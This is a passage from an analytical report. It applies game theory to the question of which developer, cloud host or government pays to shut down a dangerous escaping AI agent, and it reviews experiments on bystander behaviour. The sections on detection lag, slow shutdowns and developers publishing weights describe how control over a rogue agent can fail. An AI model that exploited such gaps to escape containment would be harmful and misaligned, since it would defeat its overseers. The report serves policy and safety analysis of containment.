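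Nobody can act during a detection lag, however willing they are. If the lag lasts D days, the window is still open at the end of it with probability e^(−hD), and the waiting game begins only if it is. A slow shutdown also weakens the reason to act. If it takes S days to work, it succeeds with probability q = e^(−hS), so whoever acts bears c for only that chance of avoiding L. The formula for the chance that the window closes before anyone starts therefore uses qL in place of L. Even if someone starts the shutdown in time, it may still fail.

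For five companies, with L again five times c and no daily losses, the total chance of failure is as follows.

| Rate at which the window closes (h) | Everything is instant | Nobody notices for 5 days | Shutdown takes 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a day | 17% | 21% | 22% |
| 10% a day | 17% | 49% | 56% |
| 30% a day | 17% | 81% | 97% |

If a shutdown takes five days and the rate is above about 32% a day, qL falls below c and no company acts. Even a company that was the only one able to attempt a shutdown would not try, because the shutdown would probably come too late to justify c. The first column is therefore a reasonable guide only when the companies can notice and stop the system much faster than it can escape.

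These figures are based on the assumptions that all five companies notice on the same day and that everyone can see when a shutdown has begun. They are also based on a constant h, although a spreading agent may become harder to contain each day.

### When costs are private

The remaining assumption is that every company has the same cost of acting and that all of them know it. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) instead lets costs differ, with each player knowing only its own. In the paper's equilibrium, as Bilodeau and Slivinski describe it, players with higher costs wait longer, so the player with the lowest cost acts first. *Preemption Contests Between Groups* (Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg, 2019) calls delay a natural coordination device, because it can leave the job to the player with the lowest cost without anyone having to reveal a cost.

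In a simple case, suppose each company's cost of acting is equally likely to be anything between $50 million and $150 million, and each again loses a constant $10 million a day until one acts. A company with a cost of $60 million waits about 14 hours if one other company could act, and a little over five days if nine could. Its wait is proportional to the number of other companies because each of them might have a lower cost and act first.

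But a larger group is also likelier to include a company with a very low cost. Combining the two effects gives an expected delay of

((N − 1)/N) × (expected lowest cost among the N companies)/d

This formula has the same form as the earlier one but uses the expected lowest cost instead of the common cost. The table gives the delay in days for three cases, each with an average cost of $100 million. The formula and figures are original to this report and are based on a version of the game without discounting.

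| Companies able to act (N) | All costs known to be $100m | Private costs, $50m to $150m | Private costs, $0 to $200m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Very many | close to 10 | close to 5 | close to 0 |

In a large group, delay depends on the lowest cost any company could have. Li reports Bliss and Nalebuff's version of this result with discounting, in which the share of the benefit lost to waiting approaches the lowest possible cost divided by the benefit as the group grows. If the benefit is worth $500 million and the lowest possible cost is $50 million, a very large group loses about 10% of the benefit. Bliss and Nalebuff's Theorem 6 is the special case where the lowest possible cost is zero, so the loss shrinks to zero.

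When all companies are known to have the same cost of acting, the delay keeps growing with the group because no added company has a lower cost. A company with a cost of $100 million will wait only if the others act at a combined rate of 10% a day, so if every company has that cost, the delay in a large group is about ten days. A company with a cost of $50 million will wait only if the others act at a combined 20% a day. If costs are private and $50 million is the lowest possible, the delay in a large group depends on the companies with costs close to $50 million. Each of them rarely acts, but there are enough of them to keep the group's rate near 20% a day, so the delay is about five days.

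In a very large group, Battaglini and Palfrey's one-shot game has the same expected loss as the waiting game, but its loss comes from the risk that nobody acts rather than from time spent waiting.

Li extends the analysis to players who differ in ways that everyone can observe. In a very large population where several kinds of player face the same cost but value the result differently, only the highest value that any of them might have matters. Players who are sure to value the result less wait so long at the start that somebody else has almost certainly acted before they would consider acting. For AI, this suggests that adding many reluctant companies would do little to make someone act sooner if there are already many keener ones.

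In a small group, raising one company's stake can delay action. Li gives an example with three players and a cost of 1, in which the third player's maximum possible gain rises from 1.2 to 2.4. That player becomes more likely to act early, but the others know this and wait longer. Li measures efficiency by the average discount factor when someone acts, where 1 would mean immediate action and 0 would mean that nobody ever acts. This average rises from 0.43 to 0.46 if low gains are more likely than high ones, but falls from 0.82 to 0.81 if high gains are more likely. Both changes are small.

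With private costs, the chance that someone acts also falls as time passes. After a week without action, a company can infer that the others probably have high costs and are in no hurry. In the example with costs between $50 million and $150 million, the rate at which a company expects the others to act starts at 20% a day and falls towards 7%. Li also allows for players whose cost exceeds their benefit and who therefore never act. The longer nobody acts, the more likely it is that all the remaining players are of this kind.

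Competition between groups can shorten the wait. Barbieri and colleagues study several groups in which the first player to act wins a prize for its own group and the other groups get nothing. Two rival associations of security firms might be in this position if the first to expose a dangerous agent won new business for its members and the other won none. Delay falls as the number of competing groups rises. When each group is larger, a member with a given cost of acting is more reluctant to act, but the contest may still end sooner because each group is more likely to include someone with a low cost.

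### When players put off costs

The companies in these models weigh present and future consistently, whereas a person with present bias gives extra weight to whatever happens now. Economists often represent this bias with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which a payoff t periods away counts for β × δ^t of its full value. Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β, which is below 1, reduces the weight of every later payoff.

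Shi (2025), in *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemma With Procrastinators*, applies this to a two-player waiting game where the cost comes immediately and the benefit comes later. Cancelling the password fits this pattern if customers leave the same day but the lawsuits it prevents would have come months later.

Present bias can make a player delay even when there is nobody else to wait for. Without it, such a player acts immediately, because postponing a worthwhile action only reduces its value. Suppose the benefit is 1 and arrives one period after the player acts, the cost is 0.2, the discount factor δ is 0.9 and the present-bias factor β is 0.5. By Shi's formula, the player acts with a probability of only 28% in each period, and on average in period 3.6. It would always prefer to act in the next period, but it knows it will feel the same way then, so it can't count on acting later.

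Two players who can wait for each other take longer to act if both are present-biased. An example in Shi's dissertation, *Essays in Applied Game Theory* (2026), uses the same cost, benefit and δ, with a β of 0.8 for both players. Someone first acts in period 2.67 on average, where period 1 means immediate action. Solving the same equations without present bias gives 1.96, so present bias increases the average delay from 0.96 to 1.67 periods.

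A large difference in β between the players can remove the delay. As one player's β falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the expected wait in this equilibrium grows. If that player's β falls far enough below 0.5, the other player acts at once, because waiting for such a severe procrastinator would take too long. Shi finds that a difference in ordinary discount factors alone does not have this effect.

It is less clear that companies have present bias the way people do. An executive whose bonus depends on this quarter's revenue also has a reason to put off an expensive shutdown, but that reason comes from the terms of the bonus, which a board could change.

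Shi's main results assume that players know about their own bias. Players who don't may wait forever, because in every period each expects that both will soon be willing to act and sees this as a good reason to wait. If they misjudge their bias less severely, the less biased player may see that the other will delay and act immediately.

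## Which actor ends up paying?

If the possible actors would lose different amounts by acting and everyone knows those amounts, the mixed equilibrium counterintuitively predicts that the one who would lose least is the least likely to act. Experiments with pairs of players contradict this prediction.

### The odd prediction of the mixed equilibrium

Suppose only the agent's developer and one cloud host can cancel the shared password, and that ending the break-ins is worth $200 million to each. Acting costs the developer $20 million and the host $100 million, so their cost-to-benefit ratios (c/b) are 0.1 and 0.5.

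The developer gets $180 million by acting. If it waits, it gets $200 million when the host acts and nothing otherwise, so it is indifferent between acting and waiting only if the host acts with probability 0.9. The host gets $100 million by acting, so it is indifferent only if the developer acts with probability 0.5. In the mixed equilibrium, the developer therefore acts with probability 0.5 and the host with probability 0.9, even though acting costs the host five times as much.

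This happens because each actor's probability of acting has to keep the other indifferent between acting and waiting, so it depends on the other's costs, not its own. The developer loses so little by acting that it will consider waiting only if the host is almost certain to act. Cutting the developer's cost to $10 million would leave its own probability at 0.5 and raise the host's to 0.95.

In his 1993 paper Diekmann gives the general formula. The chance that player i waits is

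(bᵢ/cᵢ) × [(c₁/b₁) × (c₂/b₂) × … × (c_N/b_N)]^(1/(N−1))

With more than two players, the result can exceed 1, and then no equilibrium exists in which they all choose at random whether to act. For example, adding a second host with the same costs as the first would make the developer's result 1.58. In Diekmann's example, three bystanders watch someone drown. Only one can swim, but in equilibrium the other two are expected to jump in. He calls this very paradoxical and doubts that real people would behave that way.

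Myatt (2005) points out in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* that the reversal also appears when the players can watch each other and wait. If the developer and the host each lose $10 million a day, both are indifferent between waiting and giving in when the host gives in at a rate of 50% a day and the developer at 10% a day, so the host pays five times out of six.

There is good reason to doubt that two companies would settle into this pattern, because a small change in expectations is enough to move them to an outcome where exactly one acts. If the developer came to think that the host would act only 85% of the time, the developer's best choice would be to act for certain, and the host's best reply would be to wait for certain.

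### Why the best-placed actor may go first

The players may be able to infer from their unequal costs which of them will act. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people coordinate on whichever outcome stands out, which here is the developer acting. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared equilibria by how risky they are, and their method gives the same answer. For two players, it multiplies together what each would lose by departing from the equilibrium alone. If the developer is supposed to act, it would lose $180 million by waiting, and the host would waste $100 million by joining in. If the host is supposed to act, it would lose $100 million by waiting, and the developer would waste $20 million by joining in. The first product is nine times the second, so the equilibrium in which the developer acts is "risk-dominant".

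Bilodeau and Slivinski reach a similar result without relying on what stands out. They let the players wait, but set a final date for the game and reason backwards from it. Suppose the password expires after 20 days whatever anyone does, and the developer and host each lose $10 million a day until then, which adds up to the $200 million above.

1. Acting is worth $20 million to the developer only while at least two days remain, so it would never act after day 18. The host needs ten days to recover $100 million, so it would never act after day 10.
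2. If day 10 passes with no action, the developer knows that the host will never act. It therefore cancels the password at once.
3. Before day 10, the host can count on the developer to act by then. Waiting until day 10 costs the host less than the $100 million it would pay to act, so it waits.
4. The developer can work this out too. It gains nothing by waiting for a host that won't act, so it acts on day 0.

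If the password lasted 60 days, day 50 would be the last day when acting was worthwhile for the host, and by the same argument the host would wait from day 40 onwards. The developer would then act by day 40, which would give the host a reason to wait from day 30, and so on back to the start.

With discounting, Bilodeau and Slivinski's formula for the last worthwhile date is

t = T − (1/r) × ln(B/(B − 1))

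where T is the final date, r is the player's discount rate, and B is its daily net gain from having acted divided by r times its one-off cost. The player with the latest such date acts immediately. As r approaches zero, the date becomes T minus the cost divided by the daily gain, as in the example.

The argument works only if acting has a one-off cost, however small, that doesn't shrink as the final date approaches. If the only cost were revenue lost on each day without the password, acting on the last day would cost one day's revenue and save one day's damage, so acting would remain worthwhile to the end. The argument holds however distant the final date is, so Bilodeau and Slivinski expect the same outcome when there is no final date.

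They conclude that, other things being equal, the volunteer will be the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the most impatient player, or the one who would benefit for the longest. For example, a professor near retirement is less likely to agree to chair a department. Similarly, if the developer were going to sell the affected business in ten days, acting would no longer be worthwhile for it after day 8, and the host would have to act.

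The claim about impatience holds if two players have the same B. But B itself depends on r, so the more impatient player must then have a larger daily gain relative to its cost. If the daily gains and costs are equal, the more patient player is more likely to volunteer under the formula. With a cost of $100 million and a gain of $10 million a day, acting stops being worthwhile 10.5 days before the end at a discount rate of 1% a day, but 13.9 days before the end at 5%.

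The sociologist Weesie also studied unequal costs and timing in *Asymmetry and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (1993), which Diekmann cites on the swimmer example and on when a rational player would act. Weesie's *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (1994) explains that players choose how long to wait only if they can observe one another. Otherwise, they either act at once or never act. Backward induction therefore suits cancelling a password, which everyone notices, better than confidentially warning a developer.

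### What people do when costs differ

Diekmann tested the two predictions on 328 students at the University of Mannheim and analysed the 301 who had understood the payoffs. Each student played one version of the game once, for money and without a real partner. The benefit was always 100 points. These are the results for groups of two.

| Own cost | Other player's cost | Mixed equilibrium: share acting | Share who acted |
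|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 61% |
| 40 | 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% | 95% |
| 50 | 10 | 90% | 19% |
| 20 | 80 | 20% | 84% |
| 80 | 20 | 80% | 7% |

The fourth and fifth rows have the same cost-benefit ratios as the developer and the host. Almost everyone in the developer's position acted, but fewer than one in five people in the host's position did.

The result was less clear in groups of five. A player with a cost of 40 among four others with costs of 50 acted 30% of the time, hardly more than the 28% in groups where everyone had a cost of 50. But players with a cost of 50 acted 56% of the time when one of the others had a cost of 40. Diekmann suspected that the 56% was a fluke, since none of his earlier experiments had found so much volunteering. A 10-point difference in cost may also have been too small to single out one player in a group of five.

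*Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma* (Healy and Pate, 2009) used a wider cost gap and real groups. Its 144 American undergraduates played 24 rounds in groups of two or six that changed every round. Each player received $1.00 if anyone acted, and acting cost either 20 or 60 cents. In groups of six with unequal costs, three players had the lower cost and three had the higher. The table shows how often players acted when they knew the costs in their group.

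| Own cost | Costs of the others | Groups of two | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | All 20 cents | 51% | 26% |
| 20 cents | Some 60 cents | 92% | 53% |
| 60 cents | All 60 cents | 37% | 21% |
| 60 cents | Some 20 cents | 16% | 7% |

In the mixed equilibrium for unequal pairs, the low-cost player acts at most 40% of the time and the high-cost player at least 75%. In fact, low-cost players acted 92% of the time and high-cost players 16%.

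People who could act for 20 cents did so far more often when the other player's cost was higher than when it was the same. If the two players chose independently, these rates imply that nobody acted in about 7% of unequal pairs, compared with 24% of pairs in which both had low costs. So replacing one of two low-cost players with a higher-cost one made action more likely, because both players then knew who was expected to act. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) reports a similar advantage for unequal groups when someone has to punish a person who breaks a norm.

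The low-cost player does not always act, though. Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues retested Diekmann's conjecture in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* and found that people do not necessarily play the equilibrium in which that player acts, even when it is risk dominant.

Backward induction is also a poor predictor of when people act. Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2001), in *Volunteering a Public Service*, tested it in a waiting game and concluded that their participants did not see it as the obvious way to play. According to Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, the three players in that game knew one another's costs, and one of them should in theory have given in immediately, but they held out for substantially longer. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the participants could not predict what the others would do and tried to maximise their expected payoffs.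 Hörisch and Kirchkamp ran their own experiment, in which two players competed for a prize without knowing each other's costs, and found that players gave up sooner than the theory predicts. Unequal costs therefore seem a better guide to who will act than to how soon.

### Giving up the power to act

Being the obvious volunteer is a disadvantage. The developer in the example gets $180 million, while the host gets the full $200 million because it is worse placed to act. In Chicken, a driver can escape this role by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, so the other driver has to swerve. The developer can do the same by destroying its means of cancelling the password. The host is then the only one left that can act, and it will pay $100 million because it would otherwise lose $200 million.

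The table shows the payoffs in millions of dollars, with the developer's first, if both must decide at the same time whether to keep this power. It assumes the developer cancels the password if both keep the power.

| | Host keeps the power | Host gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps the power** | 180, 200 | 180, 200 |
| **Developer gives it up** | 200, 100 | 0, 0 |

If both companies give up the power to stop the agent, nobody can stop it and both get nothing. The developer should therefore give up its power only if the host will keep its own. The host gains nothing directly by giving up its power, but doing so first would force the developer to keep its own. The companies are now competing to give up the power first, and if they do so at the same moment, they get the result both wanted to avoid. Even if only the developer gives up its power, it saves $20 million by making the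 host spend $100 million.

A commitment not to act works only if the other actor sees it before choosing, believes it cannot be undone, and is still able and willing to act. A public promise never to act is weak, because a company will probably break it if the danger grows and breaking it becomes worthwhile. In the basic war of attrition, a threat to wait forever can succeed, but only because the other player gives in at once and never tests it. Myatt shows that if there is even a small chance that the other player cannot give in, a player with little reason to hold out can no longer make this threat credibly.

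A company can also make itself unwilling to act without losing the ability. If the host signed contracts that fined it more than $100 million for cutting customers off, the fines would raise the cost of acting above the $200 million it stood to gain. Insurance that covered most of its losses from the break-ins would have the same effect by reducing what it gained from acting. But customers and insurers could later agree to waive these terms, so the commitment holds only if they refuse to renegotiate.

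A developer's firmest way to commit to leaving a shutdown to others is probably to publish the model's weights, the numerical values that anyone needs to run a copy. It cannot then shut down copies that others run, even if it published the weights for research or to win customers. But a release may create so many copies that no single host can end the danger, and then the developer has not passed the job to anyone. The shutdown requirement in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would limit a developer's ability to give up control in this way.

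Governments are less able to commit to not intervening. A legislature can repeal such a promise, and voters will press it to do so once the damage becomes serious. Developers and hosts that expect this have a reason to wait for the government to act.

### Developer, host and government

A government usually has the largest stake, because it answers for damage to a whole country, but it is not necessarily the one that acts. In Bilodeau and Slivinski's model without discounting, who acts depends on how many days of each actor's own losses would equal its cost of acting. The following figures are invented and again assume that the password expires after 20 days.

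| Actor | Loss per day | Cost of acting | Days of losses equal to the cost | Last worthwhile date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $10 million | $20 million | 2 | Day 18 |
| Government | $100 million | $400 million | 4 | Day 16 |
| Host | $10 million | $100 million | 10 | Day 10 |

Here the developer acts, which is also the cheapest outcome overall. But if a shutdown would make it miss a product launch and raise its cost to $60 million, its last worthwhile date would fall to day 14. The government would then act at a cost of $400 million, even though the developer could do the same job for $60 million. Making the developer liable for another $10 million of damage a day would move its date to day 17, and the developer would again be the one to act.

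The developer might also act first because it dislikes how the government would do the job. Bilodeau and Slivinski find that such preferences make no difference as long as each player would still rather leave the job to any of the others. But if the developer expected the government to take all its models offline, which would cost it $50 million, it would rather spend $20 million to cancel the password itself. It would then try to act first, and the game would no longer be a war of attrition.

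A disputed ranking is more dangerous than an unfavourable one. Suppose acting would cost the developer $60 million. The developer thinks it would cost the government $400 million, but the government puts its own cost at $700 million because it fears lawsuits. The government's last worthwhile date for acting is then day 13 by its own estimate and day 16 by the developer's. The developer's date is day 14, so each thinks the other has the later date and waits for it to act.

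In Myatt's model, where players do not know each other's true position, the player expected to give in does so almost immediately, even if it had more reason to hold out. A company therefore gains by persuading others that a shutdown would ruin it, whether or not that is true. Myatt adds that a player who looks likely to lose may keep waiting if new evidence could change which player is expected to give in. The prediction of an almost immediate concession also weakens when the final date is not very distant. In one of his examples, the player expected to give in, if it has a typical valuation, still outlasts its opponent 15% of the time.

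Healy and Pate ran half of their sessions without telling players what acting would cost the others. For pairs with unequal costs, their averages imply that the low-cost player acted about 77% of the time in these sessions, compared with 92% when players knew each other's costs. The high-cost player acted about 38% of the time, compared with 16%. If the players' choices were independent, hiding the costs roughly doubled the chance that nobody acted, from 7% to 15%, and also the chance that both players acted and paid.

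## Do people behave as the models predict?

In the mixed equilibrium of Diekmann's game, as a group grows, each member becomes less likely to act and it becomes more likely that nobody does. Experiments support the prediction about individuals fairly well but mostly contradict the one about groups. People often act less in a group than they would alone, but in large groups enough of them still act that someone nearly always does.

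### Groups in the laboratory

Goeree and colleagues tested both predictions together. According to *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), their participants played 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. People volunteered less often in larger groups, but larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer.

Goeree and colleagues explain this with quantal response, a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, especially when little depends on the choice. In the usual version, the odds that a player acts are

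p/(1 − p) = e^((b × (1 − p)^(N−1) − c)/μ)

The formula divides the expected gain from acting instead of waiting by μ, the amount of noise in people's choices. As μ approaches zero, the formula gives the mixed equilibrium. The table uses a benefit of 10, a cost of 2 and an invented noise level of 1.

| Players able to act (N) | No noise: each acts | No noise: nobody acts | Noise: each acts | Noise: nobody acts |
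|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4.0% | 71% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13.4% | 38% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 16% | 16.7% | 24% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 18.4% | 16% | 3.0% |

In this example, noise makes a pair less reliable and a large group more reliable. A player in a very large group has almost no reason to act, but still has at least a 12% chance of doing so. Since one volunteer is enough, a large group is almost sure to contain someone who acts against their own interest.

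Kopányi-Peuker used much larger groups and had each of the 648 participants, in Amsterdam and Valencia, play only once. Everyone in a group gained €10 if anyone volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. The predictions below come from the mixed equilibrium.

| Group size | Cost | Predicted share acting | Share who acted | Predicted chance of a volunteer | Groups with a volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
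| 3 | €5 | 29% | 31% | 65% | 22 of 33 |
| 15 | €5 | 5% | 20% | 52% | 6 of 6 |
| 39 | €5 | 2% | 23% | 51% | 1 of 1 |
| 103 | €5 | 1% | 21% | 50% | 1 of 1 |
| 3 | €8 | 11% | 20% | 28% | 13 of 32 |
| 15 | €8 | 2% | 11% | 21% | 6 of 6 |
| 39 | €8 | 1% | 23% | 20% | 1 of 1 |
| 92 | €8 | 0.2% | 18% | 20% | 1 of 1 |

Fewer people volunteered in groups of 15 than in groups of three, although the difference was at best weakly significant. The rate did not keep falling in larger groups. Kopányi-Peuker suggests that people who played repeatedly might learn to volunteer less. But Goeree and colleagues' participants had 20 rounds to learn, and their larger groups were still less likely than smaller ones to end up with no volunteer.

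In Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, the only groups without a volunteer were groups of three. When the cost of volunteering was higher, 19 of the 32 groups of that size had no volunteer. The success of large groups is therefore little reassurance when only a handful of companies can cancel an AI agent's password.

### People who won't act even when alone

Groups may also do better than one person because some people refuse to help even when nobody else can. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer’s Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, ran a waiting game with 80 participants. A victim started each round with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander paid 4 points to stop the loss. Bystanders gained no money from helping, so b was the value they placed on the victim's welfare. In the main part of the experiment, each bystander chose in advance how long to wait before helping.

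| Bystanders | Chose to help at once | Chose never to help | Victims who got help | Average time until help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 75% | 5.6 seconds |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 93% | 4.2 seconds |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 98% | 3.2 seconds |

When others were present, most people delayed helping but did not refuse altogether. Campos-Mercade takes this as evidence that they still felt responsible and hoped someone else would help first, as players do in a war of attrition. Victims were still more likely to get help from a group than from one person. The differences in average time were not statistically significant.

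*When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) adds people who are unwilling to act to the volunteer's dilemma. If enough members of a group are willing, they make up for the unwilling ones, just as companies that notice a danger make up for those that don't, so the chance that nobody acts is still (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). One person picked at random fails to act whenever that person is unwilling, so a group is safer than one person if the share of unwilling people is larger than the chance that nobody in the group acts. With c/b at 0.2 and a group of five, that chance is 13.4%.

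This explains why a group can do better than one person, but not why groups would keep improving as they grow. If 70% of people are willing and c/b is 0.2, the formulas give a failure rate of 30% for one person and 9% for two or three, but 13% for five and 17% for ten. Noise, or people acting for some reason other than the result, better explains what happened in groups of 15 or more.

Campos-Mercade tested the model on 378 people, who could each pay €3 to give €5 to someone who had nothing. Some participants then learned how many of the six people in their pool had paid when each was the only one who could help. Among those who had paid themselves, about 85% did so again when they alone could help, regardless of how many others in their pool had paid. When three people could help, 60% paid if few others in the pool had paid before, but only 40% if most had. In the more generous pools, recipients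 were more likely to get the money when one person could help than when a group could.

If companies respond in the same way, a public list of those that had promised to shut down a rogue agent could make each of them less likely to do it. The promises would have to be binding, or other companies might rely on a promise that isn't kept.

### A test at work

*Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports a larger field experiment in which group size made no difference. The researchers hired workers through an online job platform to rate forum comments for hate speech, then asked each worker to volunteer for 30 more comments. If anyone in the team agreed, every member received a bonus of €0.90. More than 2,000 workers took part, and between 51% and 55% volunteered whether their team had 3, 30 or 300 members. A second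 experiment with 2,733 participants gave nearly the same rates.

The workers found the job a burden. When they worked alone, 68% continued for the bonus and only 27% continued without it. About 93% correctly recalled their team's size. If each worker had a 53% chance of volunteering, a team of three would have no volunteer about 10% of the time, and a team of 30 would almost always have at least one. But in a team of 300, about 160 people would do a job that needed only one.

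Workers who thought a teammate would volunteer were more likely to volunteer, the opposite of what Campos-Mercade's participants did. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that workers did not want to seem selfish when others were helping. But Hillenbrand and colleagues only observed these beliefs, and generous people may both volunteer more and expect others to do so. Campos-Mercade changed what participants knew about one another, which gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, although the setting was more artificial.

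Hillenbrand and colleagues think the workers ignored team size because the ratings were useful for research. They tested this with 338 people. When they said that nobody would use the extra ratings, 72% volunteered in teams of three and 55% in teams of 30. When they stressed that the ratings mattered, the figures were 73% and 64%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The two drops differ by only about 8 percentage points, which is weak evidence in a sample of this size. If the explanation is right, it is encouraging for AI, since stopping a dangerous system has a very clear purpose, but the workers gave up only about a quarter of an hour, and acting against such a system could require a much larger sacrifice.

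### People who want to be the one to act

Some people would rather do a good deed themselves than have somebody else do it. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) designed an experiment to find them. In groups of two to eight, everyone except one member received $10. Any of the others could offer to pay $1 or $4 to help that person, and only the first to volunteer paid. Participants had 30 seconds to volunteer, and they could choose in advance to do so at the first possible moment.

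Bergstrom and colleagues sort people into three main types. "Let-me-do-it" types want to be the one who helps, so they volunteer at once. "Last-resort" types will help if nobody else does, so they do better by waiting until the last moment. "No-not-me" types would rather leave the person without help than provide it themselves. The share of people who refused when only they could help gives an estimate of how common this last type is.

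| Cost of helping | Did others learn who had paid? | Volunteered at the first moment | Refused when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | No | 22% | 21% |
| $1 | Yes | 36% | 17% |
| $4 | No | 15% | 40% |
| $4 | Yes | 19% | 42% |

When at least two people could help, the share who volunteered at the first moment did not vary significantly with group size. A minority can therefore rescue a large group. If 15% of people act at once regardless of what others do, a group of thirty will contain at least one such person more than 99% of the time.

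In smaller groups, such a minority may achieve nothing, because others act less when they can rely on it. Suppose that 15% of players are eager and always act, everyone knows this, and c/b is 0.2 for the rest. In a group of ten, players must act 16.4% of the time on average for the rest to be indifferent between acting and waiting. The rest therefore act just often enough to raise the average from 15% to 16.4%, and the chance that nobody acts is 16.7%, the same as without eager players. With eleven or more players, the rest never act, so the chance that nobody acts is 0.85^N, which is 4% for twenty players and less than 1% for thirty. If only 1% of players were eager, they would make no difference until the group had more than 160 members. These figures are an original calculation that combines Bergstrom and colleagues' eager type with Diekmann's game.

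Such an eager minority probably would not exist among firms if acting cost billions. In Bergstrom and colleagues' account, a person is eager only if the satisfaction of being the one who helps is worth at least the full cost. Adding $3 to the cost reduced the eager share from 22% to 15% when helpers were anonymous, and from 36% to 19% when others learned who had paid. Even these figures may be too high, because when helping cost $4 and others would learn who had paid, about half of those who volunteered at once later said they would prefer someone else to pay.

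A board might value being first because customers would trust the company more, but that trust would have to be worth billions. Most AI systems can be shut down by only a few companies, too few to rely on one of them being unusually eager to act first. An eager minority is more plausible among the many people who could expose a danger, since one of them may be conscientious enough to accept even severe consequences.

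### Emergencies and calm bystanders

The 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York prompted research on bystanders. Newspapers claimed that almost 40 neighbours had watched without calling the police, but Kopányi-Peuker notes that later researchers found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses.

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested whether people respond less to an emergency when others are present. Each group had one real participant, and the rest were the researchers' assistants, one of whom pretended to have a seizure. Groups ranged from two to six people, including the victim, and participants were less likely to report the emergency in larger groups. Kopányi-Peuker points out that this design shows how one person behaves but not how often a real group would fail to report the emergency.

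Later reviews also found that each person is usually less likely to help in a group than alone. According to Campos-Mercade, this was true in 89% of the studies in Latané and Nida's 1981 review and 70% of those in the 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues. But Campos-Mercade also calculated, for 80 of the studies in the 2011 analysis, whether the victim was more likely to get help from one person or from a group. The victim's chances were better with one person in 32 studies and with a group in 48. They tended to be better with one person only where more than about 80% of people would help when alone.

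In 2020, Philpot and colleagues studied surveillance footage of real incidents in several countries and also found that, on average, people in need were more likely to get help when more bystanders were present. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports a similar result from the laboratory, where each person gave less often when others could give too, but the recipient ended up better off.

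In another 1968 experiment, Latané and Darley let smoke seep into a room where participants were sitting. People were again less likely to respond in larger groups, even though they might be in danger themselves. One explanation is that each person looks at the others to judge whether there is an emergency. If everyone stays calm while deciding, each person may conclude that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

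Companies that see strange traffic from an AI agent could make the same mistake. Suppose one company thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is dangerous. It also believes that each of four other companies had a 50% chance of acting by now if the agent were dangerous, and no chance otherwise. If none has acted, it should lower its estimate to 6%. With nine other companies, it should lower it to 0.2%. But if the others are only waiting to see what happens, their inaction is weak evidence that the agent is safe, and the company would be wrong to lower its estimate so far.

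The laboratory games did not test how people act when they are unsure of the danger. Campos-Mercade's bystanders knew exactly how much the victim was losing, and the players in the other experiments knew what would happen if nobody volunteered. The results are therefore a better guide to how people would behave in an AI incident once everyone agrees that the system is dangerous than in the days before that.

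Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, derive the bystander effect from fear of embarrassment alone. In their model, a person considers the chance r that any one observer will disapprove of stepping in. With N witnesses, the chance that at least one observer disapproves is

s = 1 − (1 − r)^N

The observers are the other witnesses and the person who may need help. If embarrassment hurts x times as much as approval pleases, a witness acts only when s, the chance of disapproval, is below 1/(1 + x). For example, if x is 2, the limit is 1/3. If r is 12%, s is 32% with three witnesses and 40% with four, so a witness acts when there are three but not when there are four. Witnesses in the model don't consider whether someone else will act.

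Ng and Clifton compared the model with 42 studies. People seemed less likely to act in larger groups when the situation involved money, dropped objects, smoke or online requests. Group size had no clear effect for falls, injuries, medical emergencies or crimes. Ng and Clifton did not fit the model to the studies because most covered only two or three group sizes. They also concede that many of the results would fit diffusion of responsibility as well.

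The explanations call for different remedies in an AI incident. If companies hold back because each hopes another will act, making one of them responsible could solve the problem. A company that fears looking foolish over a false alarm may hold back even when it knows nobody else will act. Clear evidence of danger should reduce that fear, but it would not stop companies from waiting for one another.

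### From individuals to firms and states

The costs in these experiments were a few dollars or euros, or a few minutes of work, so people could be generous or careless without losing much. In the noisy-choice example, all ten players fail to act 6.4% of the time. If the benefit and cost are ten times larger and the noise stays the same, this rises to 15.3%, close to the 16.7% for players who make no mistakes. A company that might lose hundreds of millions of dollars will probably calculate more carefully than a student who might lose €8. Companies may also differ from the average participant in other ways. In Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, people with a background in economics volunteered less often than others.

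Most participants were also anonymous strangers who could not talk to one another. Companies and governments usually know who else could act and can contact them, which should make it easier to agree on a volunteer. But they can face lawsuits or public anger if they act and are wrong. When Bergstrom and colleagues revealed helpers' identities, the helpers could get credit but did not risk blame.

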